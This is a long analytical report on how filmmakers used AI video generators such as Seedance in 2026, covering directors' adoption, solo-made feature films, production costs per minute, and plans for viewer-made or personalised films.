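Martin Scorsese's reported use of AI is the most modest. TheWrap and *Crossed Wires* (Sidley, 2026) report that he embraced it for previsualisation in the first week of June 2026. Those images need not appear in a film, but Erwin also started with previsualisation, and some of his planning images ended up on screen.

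Steven Soderbergh has defended his use of AI in person. He put about ten minutes of AI-generated images into a documentary about John Lennon's last interview and said the film was better with them. According to Film Pro, he suspects the argument would have been very different if the same images had taken two years and $2.5 million of conventional effects work.

David Fincher confirmed in November 2026, after weeks of speculation, that he had used AI in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film starring the real Brad Pitt. Strange (2026) writes in *Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* that he used it throughout the film. Fincher rejected the idea that AI was "hurting cinema", according to The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn't "Hurting Cinema"* (2026). Welch (2026) reports in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* that he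 told a podcast the filmmaking he had in mind was still "based on real human beings".

### What effects professionals object to

Many effects artists doubt that a generator can give a director exactly the picture he asked for. Alexander Gorokhov of CGF, a Russian effects studio, writes in *Seedance 3.0 and New Neural Networks Don't Worry Me* that none of the studio's projects contain a fully generated frame. His artists use AI images to communicate with each other. One might send a picture with a note that one spot is exactly right and everything else is wrong, and an effects artist can then build the whole shot around that spot. Someone working only with prompts has to generate the picture again and may lose the spot while fixing the rest.

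Bryn Mooser, who runs the AI studio Asteria, says in *Hollywood’s pivot to AI video has a prompting problem* that filmmakers often need control "down to the pixel level" and that a text box cannot provide it.

Filmmakers can regain control in several ways, but these reduce the savings. Asteria trains a separate model for each project on original artwork. Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, had her team animate every frame of the short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* and then used a custom Google model to add to the images in a style she had chosen. She told TheWrap that this probably made the film more expensive than ordinary animation.

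A cheaper solution is to generate one element at a time. For the Chinese television drama *Zaochun Qinglang*, the crew lit the actors as if by a bonfire and added generated flames later. An artist can move or replace such flames without altering the footage of the actors. DoNews reports that Seedance made 918 shots for the series, or 46 minutes of finished video. The shots average three seconds, so the short length of AI clips is less of a handicap than it might seem.

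Consistency between clips is a bigger problem. Amit Jain, Luma's chief executive, told Roettgers that the company used to offer studios a video model as a substitute for a camera, but then learned that a clip of 10 to 16 seconds was "not a scene". Luma and Google now sell AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of the work and keep track of earlier decisions. In Google's Flow, for example, a user can save a character and add it to later prompts by name.

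Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released on 31 July 2026, also addresses this. It doubles the maximum length of a generation to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 reference files, compared with 15 for Seedance 2.0. Tykwer's film would be a severe test because a single shot of 10 to 12 minutes would require joining at least 20 to 24 generations without visible breaks. When the camera turns away from part of a room and then back, every object has to be where it was. According to DoNews, the team ran tests and became convinced that the model could do this.

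Low resolution was the easiest objection to answer. Seedance 2.0 natively produced at most 720p, which looks soft on a cinema screen. Filmmakers could enlarge the picture with upscaling tools, but these have to invent the missing detail. On 22 October, ByteDance gave 20 studios and directors trial access to a version of Seedance 2.5 that produced 4K video, which has about nine times as many pixels as 720p. It opened this version to all developers on 16 November. Deng Lin, a Chinese producer who had tried it, said its stable picture was good enough for cinemas.

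That removes an obstacle to delivering a film, though the praise comes from testers ByteDance chose. It does not help with control, and a cinema screen makes a badly generated hand easier to see.

AI video is still awkward to revise. Directors and producers ask for small changes up to the last moment, and effects companies plan for them. A filmmaker quoted in Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026) said that when AI video had glitches, the team either repaired them with traditional effects or changed the storyboard and the editing. Changing the story to suit the tool is reasonable for a short film, but a studio that has already approved a scene is less likely to accept it. The makers of *Zaochun Qinglang* prepared a conventional version of a mudslide in case the AI one failed. They used the AI version, but paying for a backup reduces the savings.

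In September, ByteDance added a draft mode to Seedance 2.5 to reduce the cost of repeated attempts. The user tries a shot at 480p and pays for 1080p only after choosing a version. ByteDance calculates that this saves 57 per cent on a five-second clip that takes four attempts. Assuming that means four drafts and one final version, each draft costs less than a fifth as much as a finished clip. The saving depends on how closely the final version follows the draft.

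Some effects professionals are more enthusiastic. Duncan McWilliam, the founder of Outpost VFX, said at ByteDance's Cannes event that in conventional production a film passes from one department to the next, and each interprets the instructions slightly differently. If everyone can see a generated version before the shoot, they can work towards the same picture. Gorokhov uses AI for much the same purpose, though he refuses to put generated frames in a film. So the two men mainly disagree about the final shots, where a single wrong detail matters most.

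### Who was using AI before February 2026

Erwin, Aronofsky and Liman had all committed to AI before the Cruise–Pitt clip appeared. The others' use became public later, but that does not always mean they started later.

| Director | Earliest dated use or announcement | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Erwin | 2025, first season of *House of David* | Erwin |
| Darren Aronofsky | 2025, as executive producer of the hybrid short *Ancestra* | Sundance Institute |
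| Doug Liman | 2025, when his producers set up the process for *Bitcoin* | The producers, and TheWrap's visit to the set |
| Luc Besson | May 2026, announcement of *The Furious Five* | His studio's chief executive, at ByteDance's event |
| Martin Scorsese | June 2026, previsualisation | Press reports |
| Tom Tykwer | After the release of Seedance 2.5 in July 2026 | A promotional article |
| Michel Hazanavicius | September 2026, when Maraval spoke about *The Third Hand* | Maraval |
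| David Fincher | November 2026, when he discussed *Cliff Booth* | Fincher |

Fincher must have used AI well before he discussed it, since viewers were searching the trailers for generated shots months earlier. Hazanavicius may also have started before September. Besson and Tykwer are the only directors in the table whose projects clearly depend on Seedance, and their accounts most need independent confirmation.

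## Films generated by one person or a small team

Jon Erwin, Doug Liman and David Fincher all had studios or investors behind them when they used AI. A larger hope is that people with neither could generate an expensive-looking film at a computer. No Film School's *George Miller Is Not Afraid of AI Films* quotes Miller, the Australian director of the *Mad Max* films, as saying that AI will open screen storytelling to "anyone who has a calling to it". He knew children not yet in their teens who were using it. "They don't have to raise money," he said, calling this "way more egalitarian".

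Miller made these remarks to The Guardian before leading the jury of an AI film festival in Australia. IANS's *‘Mad Max’ director bats for AI* reported them in October 2025, four months before the Cruise–Pitt clip. He argued that filmmaking has always selected people for their access to money as well as their talent, and that AI could make that access unnecessary. Even Roger Avary, who had an Oscar, said he had struggled to get funding. Miller qualified his description of what the children were doing, saying they were making films, "or at least putting footage together".

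Pax Chen is an electrical engineer by training whose studio generated *Trace Project*, a film about Singapore's first astronaut on Mars. *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026) reports Chen's view that Asian viewers may not often see themselves in Hollywood films, and that AI helps filmmakers get around this.

Yang reports that the Chinese director Jia Zhangke, who won the top prize at Venice in 2006, compared adopting AI to a writer's switch from pen and paper to a computer at ByteDance's event in Cannes in May 2026. Jia said ordinary people could now generate the worlds they imagine, and that Seedance 2.0 had largely solved the old problem of characters and places changing between shots.

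Jia's comparison fits the convenience of the tools better than the work itself. A word processor makes a sentence easier to revise, but a video generator supplies faces, gestures and lighting that the user never described. Novelists also worked alone long before they had computers, while most filmmakers needed a crew. Aitore Zholdaskali, who directed the generated feature *Hell Grind*, draws a closer parallel with music, though singers who record on laptops still do their own singing. He says making an album also took investors and a big company until the laptop changed music.

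Jia seems to want to work with both AI and a camera. In February 2026 he released a short made with Seedance 2.0 in which he talks to his AI double. According to TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked*, both versions of him are generated. He later said in The Standard's *Chinese filmmaker Jia Zhangke on ai change*, "I still like to document real life." At Venice he likened filming with AI to playing chess at home and filming with a camera to climbing a mountain, according to Caligari's *Jia Zhangke reflects in Venice on the future of cinema*. He told the Cannes audience that he hoped to use Seedance for a film about worlds the eye cannot see.

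### *Catacombs* and *Hell Grind*

Kévin Mendiboure had the idea for *Catacombs*, a short film with a robot and a ruined Paris, ten years before he made it, but had thought it unmakeable. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that Mendiboure worked alone and generated 3,229 clips in 242 hours. That is about 13 clips an hour for the equivalent of six full working weeks. These totals do not show how long the finished film is or what share of the clips he kept.

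*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute action fantasy about four street thieves, one of whom falls through a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells access to AI video generators, made it with Seedance 2.0 and two models of its own. The first 25 minutes contain 253 shots and took 16,181 generations, or about 64 for every shot used, according to the company's press release in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*.

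According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, each generation was about 15 seconds long, so the team produced about 67 hours of raw video for 25 minutes of film. If Mendiboure was equally selective, his 3,229 generations would have yielded about 50 shots, or roughly five minutes of film.

Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen International that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors made *Hell Grind*, most of them working together in Almaty, Kazakhstan. The production took about two weeks, but Mashrabov said the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years.

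The company gives the total cost as under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing, but doesn't itemise wages. That leaves less than $100,000 for everything else, which would be less than $480 a day for each of the 15 people over 14 days, with nothing for the years of writing. The budget may leave out some of the labour, for example if Higgsfield's own employees worked on the film as part of their normal jobs.

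The computing figure is also ambiguous because Higgsfield was its own customer. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the budget reflects what the generations cost, or would have cost, on Higgsfield's platform. If the rest of the film needed as many attempts per minute as the opening, the team made about 61,000 generations. At the reseller's price of $4.50 for 15 seconds of Seedance 2.0, those would cost about $277,000, so $400,000 is a believable retail price. Higgsfield may have paid less, but an outsider would have to pay the retail price.

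Mashrabov estimated that a comparable conventional film would cost around $50 million. No one had budgeted *Hell Grind* that way, so his hundredfold saving is a sales claim. Chang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the film premiered at an AI film summit near the Cannes festival. Some headlines wrongly implied that it premiered in the festival itself.

Mikhail Kumarov, another of the film's directors, said, "The future is one person making a whole film." *Hell Grind* was far from a one-person film. At Mendiboure's pace, one person would need about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to make 61,000 generations.

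### The Tribeca feature

*Dreams of Violets* is much closer to being one person's film. The 75-minute drama, set in Tehran during the protests of January 2026 and the killing of civilians that followed, premiered at New York's Tribeca Festival on 10 June. Its director, Ash Koosha, left Iran in 2009 with his brother Pooya. They founded Fountain 0, the AI film company that produced the film.

Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026) says that Ash generated the film at night over two months while working a day job, and that it cost $2,000. The company's chairman called it "truly a one man production", although Pooya did the post-production. The brothers based the images on news reports, photographs and eyewitness accounts. The film would probably not exist without AI, since Ash was a first-time director with an urgent subject and no way to shoot in Tehran.

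The $2,000 figure is hard to reconcile with *Hell Grind*. At the reseller's price for Seedance 2.0, it would buy 111 minutes of raw video, or about one and a half attempts at each second of a 75-minute film. With as many rejected clips as *Hell Grind*, generating the video alone would have cost more than $200,000. Koosha may have used cheaper models or accepted far more of his first attempts. Fountain 0 also credits software that the brothers developed, and the $2,000 probably excludes their time and the cost of developing it.

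The company described the film as the first fully generated "live-action" feature at a major festival. No camera filmed any action, so "live-action" presumably means that the pictures look like photography rather than animation. Without that qualification the claim would be doubtful, because the Berlin festival had already shown Cao Yiwen's *What's Next?*. Bodrojan notes in *Recombinatory Hallucinations* that it consists entirely of generated images, and CRI's *From Seedance 2.0 to the Berlinale* (2026) called it a "one-man film". The filmmaker Hooroo Jackson claims in *Notes on the Genesis Run* to have released a fully AI feature, made completely alone, in July 2023. So people were generating long films by themselves well before Seedance 2.0, which mainly improved how such films could look and sound.

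Koosha's second feature, *Odysseus: The Fall*, runs for 135 minutes and took him three months to make, with a budget "in the mid five figures", according to Fstoppers. Even at $40,000, the budget would be 20 times that of *Dreams of Violets*, for a film less than twice as long. Koosha wrote and directed it, composed the music and gave Odysseus his own face. He also used the likenesses of twelve people he knew, and The A.V. Club reports that humans provided the voices.

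### Chinese short dramas and the cost per minute

The lowest prices for long productions come from China. Ang cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin that some large companies in Hangzhou generate 100-minute dramas for under 20,000 yuan ($2,981). Many of China's AI productions are microdramas, serials with very short episodes, usually made for phones. According to Chinese state media, AI generated more than 95 per cent of the roughly 120,000 microdramas released there in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none a year earlier.

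These dramas show that long AI productions can be made cheaply and in large numbers. They are weaker evidence for Miller's hope, because the cheapest ones come from large companies, which can spread the cost of staff, software and standard characters over many titles.

Short films vary just as much in price. The Singaporean producer Joel Boh spent 8,000 Singapore dollars ($6,315) on *Bersama Majulah*, a four-minute film about a zombie attack. A hip-hop musician from Las Vegas made the seven-minute *Simulation* alone for about $250, the price of two months' subscription to Higgsfield. According to DAJAI.IO's *How I Made a Blockbuster AI Short Film on a $125/Month Subscription*, the musician had no film school training.

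| Film | Length | Who made it | Stated cost | Cost per finished minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 people | Under $500,000 | Up to $5,300 |
| *Bersama Majulah* | 4 minutes | A small studio | $6,315 | About $1,600 |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes | Largely one person | Mid five figures | About $370, if the total was $50,000 |
| *Simulation* | 7 minutes | One person | About $250 | About $36 |
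| Chinese short dramas | 100 minutes | Large companies | Under $2,981 | Under $30 |
| *Dreams of Violets* | 75 minutes | One person, with his brother on post-production | $2,000 | About $27 |

The most expensive film cost nearly 200 times as much per minute as the cheapest. Part of the gap must come from what each budget includes, since few of these filmmakers seem to have counted their own time. The rest probably depends on how many clips they threw away. *Hell Grind* cost almost exactly the $5,000 a minute that Avary quoted to Joe Rogan for visual effects, and four-fifths of its budget went on computing. His price therefore looks realistic for a company that discards most of what it generates, but one person with a subscription works on a much smaller scale.

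### How a fully generated film is made

The work starts with a script, which Mendiboure considers the most important part of any film, with or without AI. Filmmakers using AI also have to turn the script into a list of shots, because the tools make only short clips. The Render, a newsletter on AI filmmaking, describes an episode of three minutes and 21 seconds whose script went through several drafts and ended up with 24 shots. AI can also help at this stage. Higgsfield's *I made a viral AI short film from scratch* (2026), a lesson that begins with planning, uses Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, alongside Seedance.

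Next, the filmmaker generates still pictures of each character and attaches them as references for every shot in which the character appears. With only a written description, such as "a woman in a red coat", the generator may produce a different woman each time.

A more careful method uses several pictures of the same character. PJ, who writes a newsletter about AI filmmaking, describes a team that generated separate close-ups, medium shots, wide shots and rear views of each character. To show the hero from behind in a market, the team used an image generator to combine his rear view, a picture of another character and a picture of the market into one still. The director avoided the tools' automatic features for references and multiple shots because he wanted to control everything on screen. PJ estimates that this added a few months to the work.

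The filmmaker then writes a prompt for each shot. Ruairí Robinson said that the Cruise–Pitt fight took a two-line prompt, though Aron Peterson doubted that this was the whole input. The prompts for *Hell Grind* often ran to about 3,000 words for 15 seconds of video. They specified the style, camera, lens and lighting, and required movement to follow gravity and inertia. Some included the phrase "no floating props".

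The next step, selecting clips, takes a long time. One person would need more than eight working days just to watch all 67 hours of clips for the first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* once. Mashrabov said there was "definitely a feeling of a slot machine", and that some shots needed hundreds of attempts before the characters stood in the right places and the action made sense.

Some clips are nearly right but need repair. The Render's team used a separate tool to correct the lip movements in one of its 24 shots. The team that PJ describes painted over images by hand for a nine-minute interrogation scene because the image generators of the time could not make the changes the team wanted.

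Sound can take just as long. Seedance 2.0 generates sound, but a character's voice has to stay the same from scene to scene, so many filmmakers make the voices separately. In *Production Journal 1*, a solo filmmaker describes recording every line about 20 times and using ElevenLabs, an AI voice tool, to turn the recordings into the characters' voices. He had never recorded a voice before and found some of the attempts embarrassing. Although he was a guitarist, he revised his music prompts dozens of times.

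The last stage is ordinary post-production. The filmmaker cuts the shots together, matches their colours and mixes the sound, usually in the same software that conventional editors use. DAJAI.IO gave one character in *Simulation* a cold, clinical colour and another a warmer one. He also added a low hum that builds through the film and background noise to make the rooms sound real.

AI does most of the drawing, lighting and animation in this process, but writing, choosing between clips, directing the voices and editing still depend heavily on the filmmaker. Kavan Cardoza, who runs a small AI studio, says in Creative Bloq's *AI filmmaking is a gimmick if you don’t know the rules* that AI is a tool whose results depend entirely on the person using it. A beginner can generate a good-looking shot in minutes but may not notice that it doesn't fit with the one before it.

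### Why a 90-minute story is harder than a 15-second clip

Shots average about six seconds in the opening part of *Hell Grind* and in *Inside the Madhouse (1887)*, a generated film based on Nellie Bly's reporting from an asylum. At that length, a 90-minute film needs about 900 shots, and even if 99 per cent of them are right, the audience will see nine flawed ones.

The shots also have to be consistent with each other. If a character cuts his hand in the tenth minute, the bandage has to be on the same hand in the eleventh. In an article about a Korean horror film with real actors and generated surroundings, Google Cloud says that most generative models lose coherence well before feature length. Reference images help keep faces, costumes and rooms consistent, but someone still has to track details like the bandage.

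Someone making a short clip can also choose a subject that suits the tool. In his notes in *The Recipe 1*, the solo filmmaker says that his fight scene worked almost immediately. A quiet scene of two people having coffee, with the camera alternating between them, was much harder than the action scenes because the models kept getting the angles wrong, and he generated hundreds of images for a few seconds of film.

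This is only one filmmaker's experience, but it matches Mashrabov's remark about characters who end up in the wrong places. It also suggests that the Cruise–Pitt fight was an easy test for AI video. A fight is fast, has little dialogue and needs no explanation, and viewers already know both faces. A feature first has to make the audience care who wins, and it does much of this through conversations.

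### One person at a computer

By December 2026, one person could generate a feature without a camera, a set or outside investors. Koosha generated two in a year. Stephan Bugaj's case is very close to what Miller hoped for. Bugaj made *The Seeker* almost alone, and he told GamesBeat in *Genvid releases sci-fi film The Seeker made with generative AI* that he could afford it without outside financing and that studios almost never approve philosophical science fiction like it.

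But both men had advantages over an ordinary user. Koosha had founded AI companies and used tools that were not on sale, while Bugaj had his Pixar experience and Genvid's software. Neill Blomkamp, who made *District 9*, has the least need of the equality Miller described. He generated the 13-minute *Nightborne* with Seedance 2.0, according to The Decoder's *District 9 director Neill Blomkamp releases first short film*. It still used the licensed faces and voices of 32 real people, and human artists drew the concept art. Blomkamp plans a full-length feature in the same format.

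The maker of *Simulation* is a better example of an outsider, but his film lasts seven minutes. James Maynard writes in AI Creator House's *Behind the Madhouse* (2026) that his film *Inside the Madhouse* took roughly 300 hours to make and runs just under 25 minutes. At that rate, about 12 hours per finished minute, a 90-minute film would take 1,080 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Someone with no savings would find this difficult even if the software were free.

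In August 2026 Higgsfield launched a free online academy that shares the prompts behind *Hell Grind* and its other films. The company also wants to attract users to its paid platform, according to Patton's *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free* (2026). The prompts could save beginners many failed attempts, but beginners would still have to decide what story to tell.

Distribution is another obstacle. Fountain 0 planned to rent out *Odysseus* on its own website for $9.99, and Genvid sold *The Seeker* the same way for $20. Mashrabov said that distribution decides a film's budget, and a lone filmmaker has no distributor to provide advertising or cinemas.

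In practice, the "one person at a computer" spent weeks or months doing the work of a writer, casting director, camera operator and editor. A few other people often lent their faces or voices, or helped finish the film.

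## Films made or altered by viewers

Ash Koosha and the other lone filmmakers spent weeks or months on a film and then looked for an audience. Some people in film and technology expect viewers to make films too, but they often treat three different ideas as one. The first is that viewers will generate new scenes with characters they already know. The second is that a service will produce a whole film tailored to a single viewer. The third is interactive film, in which the viewer chooses what happens next.

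These ideas differ widely in the technology they require. A new scene can be a 15-second clip, which Seedance 2.0 could already produce in February 2026. A film made to order requires software that can write, direct and edit 90 minutes without help. A film with several possible courses can be made with existing technology if an author is willing to make every version.

### New scenes with familiar characters

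The Cruise–Pitt fight was one of many clips that users made with Seedance 2.0 in its first days. The New York Times reports that an alternate ending to *Game of Thrones* went viral, as did a video in which the feuding rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake make peace on *The Tonight Show* and another in which Samara, the vengeful girl from the *Ring* horror films, climbs out of an old television to pet a cat.

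In a research paper quoted by ETCentric, Fable, a San Francisco company that makes AI television, had already suggested that people still upset about the last season of *Game of Thrones* could ask an AI for a new ending, perhaps with themselves as a main character. Fable also expected users to "rewrite entire seasons". The February clip was far more modest, but it showed that some people did want to do this kind of thing.

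Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, told The New York Times that her social media accounts had filled up with Seedance clips of anime, science fiction and unlikely superhero battles, but that she had seen nothing poignant or even provocative. She called such services "averaging machines" at best. That is a fair judgement of the clips as art, but a 15-second joke about a murderous ghost and a cat can be worth watching without being poignant.

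### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

Fans made these clips without the studios' permission. Disney had been planning a licensed version for its own characters. Bob Iger, then its chief executive, told investors in late 2025 that subscribers would soon be able to make AI videos for Disney+, according to GamesRadar+'s *Disney Plus to start letting subscribers create user-generated AI content*.

In December 2025, Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, would be able to generate short videos drawing on a set of more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, and Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

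The licence covered only "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded actors' faces and voices. A fan could therefore have generated Darth Vader, whose mask hides the actor, but Luke Skywalker only as a drawn or animated figure. The clips would last 30 seconds, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article in The Batch. The plan was therefore far from letting viewers make films, and Disney would have chosen which clips its subscribers saw.

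The plan was still in place on 12 March 2026, when Disney Food Blog (2026) described it in an article about Verts, Disney+'s new vertical video feed. Later that month, OpenAI abruptly closed the Sora app and the service that let other companies build on the model. *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney and OpenAI had not yet finalised their agreement and that no money had changed hands. No Sora video is known to have reached Disney+ under the agreement.

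Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. That is over $60 a month per user, several times the price of a typical streaming subscription. OpenAI reportedly moved the computing power to its coding and business products.

404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* concluded that no one wants "slop", or careless AI-generated material, on a service they pay for. The collapse of Disney's deal with OpenAI is weak evidence for that, because subscribers never had the chance to watch or ignore the videos. Fans' first reaction to the deal is better evidence. What's On Disney Plus' *Disney Pulls Out Of $1 Billion OpenAI Deal* reports that it was "not positive" and that many fans asked why the service needed such videos.

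Some people clearly did want to play with the characters, though. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* notes that activity on Sora died down after OpenAI agreed to restrict the use of studios' material. The novelty may also have worn off around then, but the timing suggests many users cared more about familiar characters than about generating video. Disney's licence might have brought some of them back, but it would not have made the videos cheaper to generate.

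Disney returned to fan videos on 5 August 2026 with a new partner, TikTok. Disney's *New Collaboration Puts Fan Creativity Front and Center* announced that TikTok would give creators material from hundreds of Disney films and series. Creators who opt in can have their videos shown in Verts as well as on TikTok, starting with a US pilot. Disney dropped the AI generator, at least for this project. Lang points out that creators will work with existing Disney material instead of generating new footage from text.

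Disney made the deal for commercial reasons, and it treats fan videos partly as advertising for the films that everyone sees. Josh D'Amaro, Iger's successor, said the deal made Disney+ "a stickier app" on which people stay longer, according to Attractions Magazine's *Disney’s TikTok creator deal follows end of $1 billion OpenAI plan*. Disney's announcement also cited a survey in which nearly half of viewers said they had watched a film or programme after discovering entertainment content on TikTok.

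### A film made for one viewer

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, gave the best-known description of a made-to-order film in an April 2023 interview with the entertainment site Collider. Landymore (2026) quotes the interview in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*. Russo imagined coming home after a rough day and asking his streaming service for a romantic comedy starring "my photoreal avatar and Marilyn Monroe's photoreal avatar". The service would produce a "very competent story" with dialogue that mimicked his voice.

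Russo's romantic comedy was a forecast rather than an actual project. In the same interview, he predicted a fully AI-generated film within two years, but the quoted remarks give no date for the romantic comedy.

Landymore concluded in April 2026 that neither of Russo's predictions had come true. This was too harsh about the first, since Hooroo Jackson says he released a fully AI feature in July 2023, three months after Russo spoke. Landymore was right about the second, and as of December 2026 no streaming service was known to have offered anything close to Russo's comedy.

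Amit Jain, Luma's chief executive, says in *If Anyone Can Make A Movie Now* (Rottenberg, 2025) that he aims to generate two hours of video "for every human every day". He argues that a video for 100 million people has to aim at the lowest common denominator, so one made for a single person is better.

Jain said prices would first have to fall about a thousandfold. The reseller's price for Seedance 2.0 supports his estimate. At $0.30 a second, two hours of video cost $2,160. A thousandth of that is $2.16, which many people might pay for an evening's entertainment.

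But this assumes that every clip is good enough at the first attempt. The makers of *Hell Grind* generated about 64 clips for every shot in its opening, and a person rejected the ones that weren't used. A viewer who has just ordered a film will not want to sort through clips. The service would need software that detects and replaces bad shots and dull scenes, which would add to the cost. Jain admitted that video models, including Luma's, were still "quite dumb", and said they needed enough general intelligence to tell a funny joke.

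Slightly changing a finished film would be much easier. Yves Bergquist, who leads an AI project at the University of Southern California's Entertainment Technology Center, told Rottenberg that a studio might learn which characters a person prefers and deliver a slightly different version. Danae Kokenos, head of technology innovation at Amazon MGM Studios, said that giving people different experiences of their favourite stories was "not quite solved yet, but I see it coming". A handful of studios were already making prototypes in 2025. Filmmakers could check a few versions of a film before release, but not a new film for every viewer.

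### Showrunner, a working service

Fable's Showrunner was the closest thing to an on-demand service that the public could try. It grew out of nine unauthorised AI episodes of *South Park*, which Fable released as an 11-minute compilation during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. According to TheWrap, their popularity led to meetings with Fox, Netflix, Paramount and Sony.

Fable launched Showrunner in the summer of 2025 with an investment from Amazon. Edward Saatchi, its chief executive, called the service the "Netflix of AI" in GamesBeat's *Amazon invests in Fable’s Showrunner ‘Netflix of AI’ interactive streaming platform*. He said people would describe the show they wanted and start watching it within a minute or two.

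Tech Edition reports that users of the service made individual scenes, not full episodes. They reached it through Discord, a chat platform, and chose one of Fable's own animated shows, such as *Exit Valley*, a satire of the technology industry. They typed a description of a scene, or let the AI decide, and received a short clip with voices. They could also upload pictures of themselves and their friends to turn them into characters. The service was free at first, and Fable planned to charge $10 to $20 a month.

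At launch, 10,000 people were testing Showrunner and another 100,000 were on the waiting list. Fable is not known to have published a later figure. TheWrap reports 8 million views for the *South Park* compilation, while GamesBeat reports 80 million for the *South Park* episodes. Even if the higher figure is right, it measures how much people watched what Fable had made, which is little evidence of how many want to make their own.

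Reviewers found the results poor. *Showrunner wants to turn you into a happy little content prompter*, a 2025 article in The Verge, describes awkward voices and oddly stiff animation. The A.V. Club's *Read This* says many of the clips were "weirdly fixated on coffee". Saatchi acknowledged that the technology suits an episodic comedy better than a long story such as *Breaking Bad*, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon-backed Showrunner launches “Netflix of AI” platform*.

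Although Saatchi promised television on demand, his users mostly generated new scenes with existing characters. Most people didn't know these characters, so the scenes lacked much of the appeal of the February fan clips. Fable was trying to fix this by licensing famous characters. USC's *Showrunner* (2025) reported that Fable was negotiating with Disney, which would have kept full ownership of its characters. No agreement is known to have followed.

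Saatchi's idea is still the most ambitious discussed here. He thinks the real change will come when AI makes films "playable", not when it makes a cheaper *Toy Story*. A studio would release an AI model along with each film, and fans would pay to generate stories in its world. He also wants fans to share in the income. He compares this to video games, which players have long modified, sometimes producing versions as popular as the originals. In a description of The AI XR Podcast's *Can Interactive, Remixable Video Actually Pay Creators*, he complains that AI filmmakers work alone on ten-second clips that have no market.

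He imagined a new *John Wick* film opening on a Friday and fans generating 30 million scenes by Sunday. If each lasted a minute, watching them all would take 57 years. Someone would have to find the good ones, and both companies that planned for this gave the job to professionals, who would have decided which fan-made scenes and episodes reached a large audience. Disney intended to choose the Sora clips for Disney+, and Fable wanted a panel of filmmakers to judge users' episodes.

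### Films with more than one course

Hooroo Jackson says he has finished several films of this kind. His website, Hooroo Jackson Films, lists *My Boyfriend is a Superhero!?*, a computer-animated feature from November 2025 that lets the viewer choose the protagonist. It has two versions, "Abigail A" and "Abigail B". *Strings*, released in February 2026, has an ending chosen at random rather than by the viewer. *Lucky Stars*, a space romance also from 2026, has ten endings. Jackson says he made all his AI features alone, each for less than $1,000.

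He describes each of the three as the first of its kind. The claim for *Strings* is doubtful, because the comedy *Clue* (1985) had three endings that played in different cinemas.

In ordinary interactive fiction, an author writes every branch in advance and the reader picks a path through them. Netflix did the same with live action in *Black Mirror: Bandersnatch* (2018). Jackson's films apparently work this way too, since he made all the versions before anyone watched them. AI lowered the price enough for one person to make ten endings, when a conventional production would have struggled to pay for two.

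Cheap footage helps less when viewers have many choices. Suppose a 90-minute film consists of ten nine-minute parts, and the viewer chooses between two options after every part except the last. If the branches never rejoin, there are 512 paths through the film, and the filmmaker has to make 1,023 parts, or about 153 hours of footage. Even at the $27 a minute that *Dreams of Violets* reportedly cost, this would come to about $250,000. Authors usually avoid the problem by letting branches rejoin, so that many choices change very little.

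An AI that generated each part after the viewer chose would need to make only ten. It could also accept choices no author had thought of, such as a request for the villain to apologise. This would differ markedly from interactive fiction, but no finished feature is known to work this way. The filmmaker would also not know what most viewers would see.

### Who wanted viewer-made films

Roger Avary is not quoted as saying anything about viewer-made films. He meant his own three features for cinemas.

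George Miller also hopes for something different. He wants more people to become filmmakers, but someone who orders a comedy after a bad day is still a viewer.

Most of the enthusiasm came from people with something to sell. Saatchi and Jain run companies that would supply the technology, while Iger wanted subscribers to spend more time on Disney+. Jackson has made the kind of films he argues for, but he also sells consulting and lectures on AI filmmaking. Russo, Bergquist and Kokenos made predictions, though Landymore reports that Russo also sits on the boards of several AI companies.

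Ken Williams, the chief executive of the centre where Bergquist works, told Rottenberg that studios and filmmakers worry about trapping audiences in an "algorithmic cul de sac", where they get more of what they already know. He compared such audiences to people who live entirely on social media and can no longer hear other voices. Rottenberg also mentions "Joan Is Awful", a 2023 episode of *Black Mirror* in which a streaming service uses a woman's personal data to turn her life into a drama she didn't ask for.

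### Whether people want a film no one else has seen

The main objection to personal films is that people like to share stories. They go to the cinema together, argue about the ending and recommend films to friends. If everyone watches a different film, they have much less to talk about. Even with Bergquist's small adjustments, two friends might disagree about what happened in a film because they had seen different versions.

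The February clips support this objection. An alternate ending to *Game of Thrones* interests people because millions watched the original and many hated it. The clips' makers also posted them for strangers to see, so they were mostly joining a public conversation rather than making personal entertainment.

The objection also concerns the author, because a viewer who orders a story usually asks for something they already know they like. Early in *Game of Thrones*, the writers execute Ned Stark, who seems to be the hero. Most viewers would have spared him if asked, and the series would have lost one of its most memorable scenes. On a related point, Campbell said that the greatest art was never made quickly or impersonally.

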